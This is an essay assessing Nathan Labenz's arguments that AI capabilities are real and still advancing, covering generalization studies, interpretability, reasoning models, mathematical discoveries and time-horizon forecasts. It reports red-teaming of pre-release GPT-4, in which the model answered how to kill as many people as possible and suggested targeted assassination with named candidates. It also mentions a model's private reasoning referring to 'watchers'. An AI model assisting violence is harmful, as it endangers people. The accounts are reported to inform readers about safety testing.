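# Nathan Labenz's arguments against dismissing what AI can do

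## Who Labenz is and what he found by testing AI models himself

Nathan Labenz is an entrepreneur and podcast host who reports on what artificial intelligence can do. He studied chemistry at Harvard and started several technology products before settling on Waymark, a company whose software turns a text description into a video advertisement. He was Waymark's chief executive until 2022 and then became its head of AI research and development, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him for its podcast in November 2023. Earlier that year he started his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, on which he interviews researchers and company founders about their work.

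Labenz came to AI through Waymark, a company that was an early customer for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. In his *AI Scouting Report*, a talk he gave to a law school programme early in 2026, Labenz recalled that GPT-3 was only good for simple jobs such as marketing copy, which was what Waymark needed. In the second half of 2022, OpenAI let him try GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, months before its public release. He joined the model's red team, the people a developer asks to probe a model for dangerous abilities and failures.

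He now calls himself an "AI scout", a title he made up for someone who finds out what AI can currently do across fields and tells others. Much of what he tells them is argument against people who think AI can do less than he believes it can. He told 80,000 Hours that the number of AI papers published each month had nearly doubled in a year and that no one, including him, could follow it all any more.

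### The two views he opposes

One is that language models are "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how such words combined in its training text, without any reference to what they mean. Much of the paper is instead about the energy that large models consume, the biases in training text that nobody has looked through, and readers who mistake fluent output for the speech of someone who means it.

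A parrot in the paper's sense can produce a sentence nobody has written before, so the paper did not claim that models only copy. The popular version of the claim is stronger, that a model can give back only what its training data contained. A model that solves an unfamiliar problem is direct evidence against the popular version, but much weaker evidence against the original claim about meaning.

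The other view, the stall claim, is that AI capabilities have stopped or nearly stopped improving. Its slogan comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, who published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. (Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains artificial neural networks with many layers.) *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a later article by another writer, credits him with the phrase. Marcus was responding to "scaling laws", which OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020. These were simple equations by which a model's performance improved as its size, training data and computing power grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Marcus wrote that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", a line he quoted again in Fortune (2025). He argued that the measures that had improved with scale were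 not measures of comprehension, and that the laws were observations that might cease to hold. Here too, the slogan is broader than the essay's argument, because "AI is hitting a wall" suggests that all progress is ending, whereas Marcus's doubts about one method are compatible with progress by another.

### Two rules for the debate

Labenz asks people on both sides of the AI debate to treat whether AI is good for us and whether it is still advancing as separate questions. He made this point in a conversation with Erik Torenberg, a frequent co-host of his, which the venture capital firm a16z posted in October 2025 as *Is AI Slowing Down?* and Labenz then republished on The Cognitive Revolution as *Is AI Stalling Out?*. They were discussing Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer who had argued in the New Yorker that progress on large language models had stalled, and who also worried that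 students were using them to avoid mental effort. Labenz agreed with much of the worry and admitted to the same laziness when he writes code, but he could not follow the step from there to the reassurance that the technology was flatlining anyway.

Labenz sorts views of AI on a two-by-two grid. One axis runs from good to bad, and the other from "not a big deal" to "a big deal". Enthusiasts and doomsayers can both fall on the "big deal" side. Labenz puts himself there too, because he expects both large benefits and large harms, and he says he struggles to understand people who think AI is not a big deal.

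The grid does not quite match the rule it illustrates, though, because whether AI is a big deal is a different question from whether it is advancing. A technology could stop improving tomorrow and still upend accounting or customer service over the next decade as businesses adopt it. It could also improve every month at things few people need. So someone might accept the claim that AI has stalled and still belong in Labenz's column, and evidence that AI already matters does not by itself show that it is still improving.

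The other rule is to separate what is true from what should be done about it. Labenz argued for it in November 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, after people on social media had seized on a small study as proof that language models cannot generalize, meaning perform well on problems unlike those in their training data. He suspected that some of the people spreading it disliked AI regulation and so welcomed any sign that AI was weak. He called keeping the two questions apart "good intellectual hygiene" and took his model from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*. In *Julia Galef*, an interview with Noahpinion, Galef defines that mindset as "the motivation to see things as they are, not as you wish they were". Its opposite is the soldier mindset, in which people look for whatever helps their own side. The name "AI scout" is a homage to the book.

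It is a good rule but hard to keep. In the same Cognitive Revolution episode, Labenz said that he resists psychologizing other people's opinions about AI, but some minutes later he attributed those opinions to people's politics. The rule also applies to people who, like Labenz, want more caution about AI, because they have their own reason to welcome signs that it is powerful.

### GPT-4 before its release

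Labenz gives his fullest account of his own testing in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that he recorded two weeks after GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. Waymark had been paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support programme, and its feedback had proved useful, so OpenAI gave it an early look at an unnamed new model in 2022. Labenz put aside his other projects for two months to test it.

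Labenz started with tasks that earlier models had failed at when he tried them. The new model could write a Waymark video script from instructions alone, with no examples to imitate. He also tested whether it could count words, which matters when a commercial must last thirty seconds. He asked for opening sentences for children's stories, each exactly seven words long, and every sentence it returned had seven words.

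Then he tried professional roles. He knew that language models make up facts and that a layman has trouble spotting the errors, so he used only consultations he had already had with a doctor, a dentist, an immigration lawyer and someone who knew about cars. He told the model in a sentence or two what role to play, described his problem as he had first described it to the human expert, and compared the advice. For the dentist, he asked about an odd lump of material that a previous dentist had stuck behind one of his teeth. The model answered that this did not sound like standard practice, listed some possibilities, and mentioned that dentists often harden one such material with ultraviolet light. Labenz had not mentioned the light, but the answer reminded him of it. The model then recommended what his next dentist had done, plus an anaesthetic that the dentist had skipped.

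He ran dozens of such scenarios and says that most of the successes required no changes to his instructions. In another, he held a phone and played an elderly relative who could not find an email. The model talked him through menus it could not see, guessing at their layout, sometimes wrongly. When one of his replies sounded slightly offended, it apologized and carried on. He described the model overall as "human-level, but not human-like intelligence".

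Using past consultations was sensible because it gave Labenz known answers to check against, but it also limited what he could find. These were mostly routine problems with settled answers, the kind people have written a lot about. He knew the right answer while he typed, and he alone did the grading. "Dozens" of trials is also a small number for judging reliability. A model that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of completing thirty trials without a failure. OpenAI's exam results, which Labenz quotes in the same episode, broadly support his impressions but are less even: GPT-4 reached about the ninetieth percentile on the bar exam and only about the fiftieth in Advanced Placement calculus.

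Labenz's method is strong against claims that AI cannot do something. During those two months he came across at least two new papers reporting that AI still failed at some kind of reasoning, one of them about reading subtle social situations. He tried a few of the tasks on the unreleased model, and it performed at about the human level. His testing was, by his own account, very limited, but a few cases are enough to refute a general claim. If a newer model can draw an inference that AI supposedly cannot draw, the claim is false, even if the model often makes mistakes. The papers were right about the models tested in them, but they were already out of date when they appeared.

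In the same episode, Labenz describes a failure in just as much detail. He wanted to know whether GPT-4 could pursue a goal too large for one session, so he set up a program, mostly written by the model, that let GPT-4 write and run code, search the web, and delegate parts of a job to fresh copies of itself. It readily used these abilities from the start. One test question was whether Queen Elizabeth was still alive, shortly after her death in September 2022 and well after the model's training data ended. The model made a reasonable plan and found the right web pages, then wrote code to check whether the page's main headline contained the exact words "Queen Elizabeth dies". The headline was worded differently, so the code returned "no" and the model concluded that the Queen was alive. Labenz had added a final step in which the model reviewed its own work, but it approved the wrong answer.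 He added a warning to the instructions that it tended to be overconfident about how websites are built, which helped somewhat, but he never solved the problem.

His other main finding was that the early version was "totally amoral, willing to do anything that the user asked". It answered when testers asked how to kill as many people as possible. When Labenz posed as someone desperate to slow down AI research, it first suggested raising awareness. After he complained that this was too slow, it suggested targeted assassination, and it named candidates when he asked. OpenAI spent about six months on the model before releasing it, and Labenz found that the public version refused to help with violence, though he reported a couple of remaining weaknesses to the company within the first week. He thought that even the raw version was probably too weak to escape human control. He concluded from the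 contrast between the two versions that making a model capable does not by itself make it behave well.

### Tic-tac-toe, apps, audits and hospital doctors

Labenz tests new models with a puzzle that a child can solve. He photographs a game of tic-tac-toe in which one player has made a mistake that lets the other force a win, and asks whether anyone can force a win from there. For example, if X takes the centre and O replies on the middle of an edge, X can take a corner next to O's mark. O then has to block the diagonal, and X's next move can threaten two lines at once. For years, the answer he got from nearly every model was that tic-tac-toe is a solved game and a player can always get a draw. In the 2025 conversation with Torenberg, he said that only the latest generation had begun to get it right, and only some of the time.

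The wrong answer was a true and very common statement about tic-tac-toe, applied to a board where it no longer held. One would expect that kind of mistake from a parrot. Labenz himself brought it up alongside the news that models from several companies had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. People who study AI use the term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness, in which a model does some hard tasks well and fails at some easy ones. It weakens arguments on both sides, because we can't conclude from a model's medal-level mathematics that it can read a tic-tac-toe board, or learn much about its mathematics from a mistake on the board.

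He got similarly mixed results from coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Replit's agent builds software from a plain description. In the Cognitive Revolution episode, he said he had "magical experiences" with its second version, in which a single request produced dozens of files and a working app. At other times the agent coded for a while and produced something broken, and a long back-and-forth followed. He doesn't say how often each happened, so his account could describe an agent that usually succeeds or one that rarely does. Replit had just released a third version that tests the app in a browser before handing it over, which suggests that broken apps were common enough to be worth fixing.

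Labenz's most commercial example came from a company he had been "working a little bit with." It had built an agent to audit packets of government documents, many of them scanned or filled in by hand, and had won a state contract covering about a million transactions a year. He said the agent "just blew away the human workers" who had done the job before, but he named neither the company nor the state and gave no error rate for the agent or the workers. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean ten thousand faulty audits a year, which could be much better or much worse than the workers' record. The contract is stronger evidence than his description, because a state agency was willing to pay for the agent.

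In the 2026 talk, Labenz reported on three models he had used together every day for several months: ChatGPT Pro and the then latest versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. He found them "step for step" with attending physicians, the senior doctors in a hospital, and "way better than the residents", the doctors still in training. He was watching real medical decisions, and evidence of that kind is scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests, but also that nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated scenarios instead of data from real patients. But Labenz is not a physician, and he judged the models largely by whether they agreed with the senior doctors. Agreement can show that a model keeps up with the doctors, but not who was right when they differed. He does not say how often they differed,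 or how often the three models contradicted one another. A user's own sense of how much AI helps can also mislead. The research group METR timed programmers who believed that AI had sped them up, and found that they had worked more slowly with it.

### His interests

Labenz is open about his financial interests in AI. He founded a company that sells an AI product, and OpenAI has published a case study about it that he calls his favourite page on the internet. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2024 *AI Scouting Report*, a talk for retail investors, he mentioned advising a firm called Athena on AI and having joined Stellus AI, which helps small and medium-sized businesses adopt the technology. By 2026 he was also doing "a little bit of angel investing". AI firms sponsor his podcast, and the episode in which he praised Claude alongside its two rivals carried an advertisement for Claude. In 2023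 he said there were few companies he was a bigger fan of than Replit.

Labenz has also urged caution about AI and acknowledged its limits, though his background would tend to make him rate it highly. In March 2023 he urged OpenAI and its competitors not to train far larger models until people understood the existing ones better, even though he stood to benefit from larger models as a customer. In the 2024 talk he told an audience of investors that general-purpose models could not, with few exceptions, do new science. He used to say that they had produced "no eureka moments", but had recently changed this to "precious few" because of a handful of results. In one of them, GPT-4 wrote better scoring rules for training a robot hand than human specialists did.

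But his fear that powerful AI may be dangerous gives him a reason to notice its power, as his investments do, so his caution does not cancel out the commercial interest. It would help more if other people could repeat his tests. Anyone with a pencil and a phone can try the tic-tac-toe puzzle on a new model, but nobody outside the unnamed company can check the auditing agent.

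## The claim that language models only repeat their training data

In November 2023, a post on X announced that a new Google paper gave evidence that transformers "cannot generalize beyond their training data". Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, so the post in effect cited research for the popular claim that these models only parrot their training data. Labenz spent much of a podcast episode arguing that the paper did not support that conclusion.

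### An experiment with lines and waves

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a small transformer at Google DeepMind on curves rather than text. Each training example was a list of positions along one curve, each followed by the curve's height there, and the model had to predict the height at the next position. Half of the curves were straight lines and half were sine waves of varying amplitude and frequency.

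After training on about a billion such lists, the model could predict the rest of a new line or wave well from some of its points, without being told which kind of curve it was. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in its input, without further training.

The team then tested the model on weighted sums of a line and a wave, w × line + (1 − w) × wave, which produce a wave that climbs or falls. Its predictions stayed reasonable when the line or the wave dominated, but became erratic when both contributed a lot. The model also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range, though it handled fairly rare frequencies.

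Several well-known people thought the paper confirmed what they already believed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that it "isn't even about LLMs" (large language models) but seemed to have popped a bubble of belief, and added "About time", Business Insider reported. Jim Fan, a scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, asked why anyone was surprised, since a basic rule of machine learning is that training has to cover whatever the test contains. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, said he had reached the same conclusion a year earlier and had been a little sad, because he had wanted to believe in "LLM mysticism".

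### Labenz's replies

Labenz's first objection, in the 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, was that this was a toy model doing a toy task. Anyone could ask ChatGPT for a poem in the style of Shakespeare about Michael Jordan's Chicago Bulls and watch it combine two things that had probably never appeared together.

He was right about the model, which had 9.5 million parameters, the values adjusted during training. That is less than a tenth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 had in 2019. The researchers called it an open question whether their findings carry over to language. They had tried to build a version that handled numbers the way a language model handles words, but could not get it to learn much.

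Labenz was less fair about the paper's purpose. Going by its title, he described it as a study of how to control a model's abilities by choosing its training data. But Yadlowsky and colleagues also asked directly whether a model can predict kinds of function that it never saw in training, and they reported "limited evidence" that it can. The workshop version (Yadlowsky 2023) used that question as its title, *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* So the viral post removed the hedges from the paper's answer about small models. Labenz did acknowledge that the "limited evidence" sentence went a bit too far.

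He also reported that Samuel Müller had overturned the result within days. Müller rebuilt the experiment in an online notebook, adding a little random noise to the training points and, as far as he could tell, keeping everything else the same. According to Labenz, the model then handled the sums. He attributed this to the noise, which he said stops a model from fitting the exact details of its training examples. Nobody can remove the noise from internet text, so he doubted that the original failure would occur in a large language model.

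In an appendix to the DeepMind paper, the researchers say that they left noise out of the results they present but found similar results when they added it. They don't specify which tests they repeated with noise, and Labenz doesn't mention the remark. If they repeated the test on sums, noise can't be the whole explanation.

A later paper gives a fuller account of when such a model will generalize. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, whose first author is probably the same Müller, trained small transformers on noisy points from lines and from waves of a single height and frequency. The models could then fit slightly sloped waves, which they had never seen. The explanation is that a well-trained model does not have to pick one curve. It can approximate an average over all the curves it has learned, weighting each by how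 probable it is given the points so far:

predicted height at x = sum over all curves of (curve's height at x) × (curve's probability given the points)

The average of a line and a wave is a sloped wave. A point slightly off a curve only makes that curve less likely if the data is noisy, but rules it out if the data is noiseless. Without noise, points from a sloped wave soon rule out every curve the model has learned. The formula then gives no answer, and the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

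The formula also implies that as more points come in, the probability should concentrate on whichever single curve fits least badly, and the average should stop resembling a sloped wave. When Müller and colleagues computed the exact answer for more points, it did get worse in this way. But their network still predicted a sloped wave, so the theory doesn't fully explain the network's success either.

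Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a small change in the training data greatly reduced a model's error on a combination it had not seen. They trained one model on five separate waves and another on four separate waves plus a single sum of two of them, with the same amount of data for each. They tested both on the sum of all four waves, which neither had seen. Given more than thirty example points, the first model had an average squared error of 0.184, about half the error of random guessing. The second model's error was 0.0007. Products of waves and functions nested inside one another were harder and took more examples.

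They also tested Meta's LLaMA-3, a real language model, on fitting nested functions. Despite its huge general training, it struggled with new combinations when its extra training included none, but managed them once it had seen a few.

This suggests a different reading of the Shakespeare example. The internet is full of parodies, so a language model's training data includes many styles applied to many unlikely subjects. The model may well be able to write the poem about the Bulls because it learned from that data how to mix styles and subjects in general. This ability is far more than repetition, but it still depends on what the data covered.

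In his best reply, Labenz accepts that models depend on their training data. Narayanan had argued that if larger models merely unlock capabilities already represented in that data, "the gravy train will soon run out". Labenz answered that the data holds far more than any person has extracted from it. GPT-4 could already use more languages than any person, although all of them were in its data. A future model trained on enough DNA might find patterns that no biologist can see. A model could therefore surpass people without going beyond its data, which would not require the kind of mysticism Masad mentioned.

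That puts Labenz closer to Fan than he seemed to notice. In the rest of the post, which Business Insider reproduced, Fan said that language models work so well because their training covers almost all the text tasks people care about. Labenz agreed about the coverage but disagreed about how much is left to discover. His view was mostly a forecast in 2023, since patterns can be present in the data without a model ever finding them. Labenz himself said of superhuman abilities, "Maybe, maybe not."

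### Whether models understand

By early 2026 Labenz was more confident. In his talk at UC Law San Francisco, he listed several beliefs about language models that he said might have been right a few years earlier but were now wrong. These included the beliefs that models don't understand anything, don't reason, and only predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

His evidence on understanding was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that the company altered in 2024 to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He explained the method more fully in The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*. As a model processes text, each layer passes its results to the next as a list of several thousand numbers. There are many more concepts than numbers, so each concept is a pattern spread across the list, and the patterns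 overlap. Anthropic's researchers used a second network to separate these patterns and found more than ten million of them. When they strengthened the one that corresponded to the bridge, Claude worked the bridge into whatever the user asked about. Wright recalled that when someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Labenz values the experiment because it is engineering. The researchers changed the pattern and got the behaviour they predicted, which is harder than telling a story about what the pattern means. He also described how researchers edited a model so that it said Michael Jordan played a different sport. The change held up when they reworded the question, and the model still said that other basketball players played basketball. A system that only stored strings of words would have no single place to make such an edit.

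This is good evidence that models represent concepts. But Labenz told the law students that the claim about understanding had been "thoroughly debunked", which is too strong for Emily Bender's version of it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other meets a bear and asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and its words connect to nothing outside the cable. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, often about things in the world. Claude's pattern for the bridge could be just a very detailed record of how people write about it, and strengthening the pattern would not show whether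 it is anything more.

Still, Bender and Koller also made predictions, and some failed. They argued that no model that learns from text alone could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which learned from text alone, was adding two-digit numbers the same year. One can still defend the argument purely as a definition of meaning, but then it can't be used to predict what a model will be unable to do.

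Robert Wright, who interviewed Labenz, suggested that models that process images weaken the objection. He granted that a text-only model has no connection between the word "apple" and apples, but a model that also processes images can name an apple it is shown. Labenz wondered why sight should be the standard, since a bat might identify an apple by echo. He proposed judging understanding by what a system can do, including through a robot's body. Neither suggestion addresses the communicative intent that Bender and Koller consider essential. Asked how words connect to the world, Labenz began his answer with "I have no idea", which seems to describe the state of the question more accurately than "thoroughly debunked" does.

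### Whether models reason, and whether they only predict

For reasoning, Labenz pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Its written working grew longer during training. At one point, it interrupted its own solution to a maths problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started to re-evaluate its approach. Labenz took this as a sign that reinforcement learning was producing new self-monitoring skills.

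Later work casts doubt on how new these moments were. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Zichen Liu and colleagues, found that the model DeepSeek had started from produced them before any reinforcement learning. They also found a flaw in the training formula that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Some of the growth in length that Labenz described as thinking "longer and longer" may therefore come from the formula.

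A model can also write "wait, let me reconsider" without reconsidering anything, simply because people write it. R1-Zero's results are better evidence. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Labenz claimed only that models reason "in the functional sense" of breaking problems down and coming at them from different angles. A gain of that size supports his claim, whether or not the model already tended to correct itself when training began.

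His argument about next-token prediction relies on the same kind of training, reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then trains it to favor tokens that lead to a correct answer or a finished task, even if no person would have written them. Labenz showed private reasoning from an OpenAI model that the research group Apollo had studied. It contained odd phrases like "disclaim overshadow" and mentions of "watchers". He said that no text on the internet looks like that, so the model can't merely be predicting internet text.

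The odd phrases are weak evidence of ability, because a model could also produce text that nobody has written by stitching words together badly. Labenz acknowledged that their cause was not well understood. The change in what training rewards matters more. A model trained this way still produces one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities, so "it predicts the next token" is still a fair description of how it writes, but no longer a full description of what it learned to do. With either kind of training, knowing that a model predicts the next token isn't enough to judge how good the result can be.

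### New discoveries

A model can't copy an answer that nobody has found yet, so new discoveries are the strongest test of the claim that models only repeat their training data. In early 2024 Labenz still thought that general-purpose models mostly failed this test. In the part of his interview that 80,000 Hours released then, the discoveries he credited to AI came from specialized systems, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system built around GPT-4 could plan the synthesis of aspirin and have a laboratory carry it out, but it could not come up with a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug. He called discovery a threshold to watch and said that crossing it would "totally change the game".

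By the October 2025 conversation with Erik Torenberg, he thought models were crossing it. One of his examples was Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which copies of the Gemini model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London had asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion was that the pieces of DNA attach to tails from a range of viruses. The researchers had reached the same answer through years of experiments but had not yet published it.

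New Scientist reported in 2025, however, that the system had worked from a 2023 paper by the team, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told the magazine that everything needed was already in print, in separate pieces, and that the system had put it together. So the co-scientist didn't repeat an answer, but it started with strong clues. Its answer was also one of several hypotheses, and the researchers could recognize it as correct only because they had done the experiments.

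In the 2026 talk, Labenz cited the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had reported that AI was solving some that were still open, and Labenz said it was solving about one every few days early that year. A proof is a cleaner test than a hypothesis because others can check it without a laboratory, but it is hard to know whether a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about. Tao has also cautioned that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that some had received little attention. The later solutions are real evidence that AI can produce new mathematics, but the number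 of solutions doesn't show how hard that mathematics was.

Neither doubt applies to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No proof existed before this one, so the training data could not have contained it.

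In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". How far Claude would have got alone is unknown. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, which weakens the objection that Claude only recombined mathematics people had already written down. Labenz had noted in 2023 that very few people ever have an idea of the kind Einstein had. If recombining known mathematics is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can infer little about a model's limits from the fact that it only recombines what is known.

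## The claim that AI progress has stalled

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fifteen months after a wave of articles suggesting that language models would not get much better. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people who had expected a leap found it ordinary. Cal Newport offered a technical explanation for their disappointment, and Labenz spent much of his October 2025 conversation with Erik Torenberg answering him.

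### Newport's argument

Two weeks after the release, Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". By his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 made their leaps through pre-training, with each model larger than its predecessor and trained on more text. Some time after GPT-4, companies kept scaling up but saw smaller gains, and from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

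Post-training led to a run of confusingly named models, such as o1 and o3-mini, that scored higher on benchmarks but, in his view, improved more narrowly. GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others, and more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back. Gary Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

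Newport still expected "incrementally better products" and thought the tools useful, especially for programming. But he doubted there would be more large leaps, so he also doubted predictions like the one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within five years. Large gains across many kinds of work would refute his view, but a few more points on a benchmark would not.

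### Labenz's explanation of GPT-5

Labenz accepts most of Newport's history. In the Labenz and Torenberg conversation, he said that the scaling law "is not a law of nature" and that nobody has a principled reason to expect it to hold forever. He also agreed that GPT-5 was not a larger model and that its gains came from post-training.

Labenz disagrees about why the companies changed course, and suspects they found "a steeper gradient of improvement", meaning a route that gives more improvement for the same money. His example is GPT-4.5, a much bigger model that OpenAI released in early 2025 and later withdrew. It had more factual knowledge, but cost over ten times as much to use as GPT-5. A smaller model that reasons well can often get the facts it needs from documents the user supplies. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training, so Labenz thought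 it too early to say scaling had stopped working.

Newport could accept nearly all of this, since shrinking returns from pre-training would make another method look cheaper. He and Labenz disagree mainly about how much progress the newer method can bring and whether pre-training is exhausted. In announcing its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits big bets on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The company is describing its own product and doesn't say how much each contributed, but it had evidently not given up on pre-training.

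Labenz argues that GPT-5 seemed like a small step partly because OpenAI had released so much between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 arrived a few months after ChatGPT, when many people were seeing such a model for the first time, whereas people compared GPT-5 with o3, which was only a few months old. He contends that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though he says no single number can settle the question.

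METR's time horizons allow a rough check. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated about nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The leaps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were therefore both around thirtyfold. But o3 had already reached 1 hour 32 minutes, as a forum user pointed out at the time (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*), so for anyone already using o3, the gain was only about 50%.

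One complication favours Newport. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that easier range, so some of its successors' apparent progress required little improvement in ability.

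Labenz's other explanation is that OpenAI botched the launch. GPT-5 used a router, which sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer. The router was broken at first, so everyone got the weaker model, and the view that GPT-5 was dumb spread quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the fault but said it had lasted only part of a day. A fault that brief could explain some angry first impressions, but hardly an article written two weeks later. The petitioners were also complaining because they preferred the old model, not because of the router.

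A model that lands exactly on trend can still be a reason to expect slower progress than before. When Labenz asked Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, about this, Mowshowitz answered that GPT-5 could have been a breakthrough and wasn't, which made the earliest dates for transformative AI less likely without making 2030 any less likely. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, took a similar view. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by that August. Instead, he saw progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

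### Labenz's numbers

Labenz supported his case with figures from memory, and most of them are close to right.

- **Context window.** This is the amount of text a model can take in at once. He said GPT-4 launched with 8,000 tokens, about fifteen pages, and that windows had since grown a hundredfold. Most users did get 8,000, though OpenAI offered some customers 32,000. The hundredfold figure fits Google's Gemini, which accepts a million tokens. GPT-5 accepts 400,000, which is about fifty times GPT-4's limit.
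- **SimpleQA.** This test asks obscure factual questions. He said that models like o3 got about 50% and GPT-4.5 about 65%, so the bigger model had picked up a third of what the others didn't know. OpenAI's own figures were 49% and 62.5%, which makes it about a quarter.
- **FrontierMath.** He said scores on this set of very hard mathematics problems had risen from 2% to about 25% in roughly a year. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported under 2% for leading models at its launch in November 2024 and about 25% for GPT-5.
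- **The Mathematical Olympiad.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind did both reach gold-medal level in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems without tools. But OpenAI did it with an experimental model that it had not released. The medal is evidence that the field was advancing, but not that GPT-5 was a big improvement.

Labenz also volunteered a figure that supports Newport's argument. OpenAI tests whether its models can reproduce code changes that its own research engineers have made. Labenz said the success rate jumped from single digits to about 40% with o3, and GPT-5 barely raised it.

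Scores on FrontierMath have risen much further since August 2025. Epoch gave GPT-5 about 8% on the hardest tier of problems. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, and the newsletter Latent Space gives 97.6%. AI has therefore kept improving at mathematics, at least, but that is also where "focused" progress would be most likely to show up, because a computer can often check the answers and so reward a model for getting them right.

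### A forecast made in autumn 2025

Labenz made one prediction precise enough to test. METR's data suggested that time horizons were doubling every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. He took the four-month figure, "just to be a little aggressive", and started from GPT-5's two hours:

time horizon after t months = 2 hours × 2^(t/4)

Three doublings in twelve months is an eightfold increase, which gives 16 hours, or two working days, by autumn 2026. Another year at that rate gives 128 hours. This is a little over three working weeks, though Labenz rounded it to two. With seven-month doublings, the figures are under seven hours in autumn 2026 and about 21 hours a year later.

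The aggressive version was too cautious. By February 2026 it implied a horizon of four to five hours, but METR estimated about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess already felt much too conservative. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, leading models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

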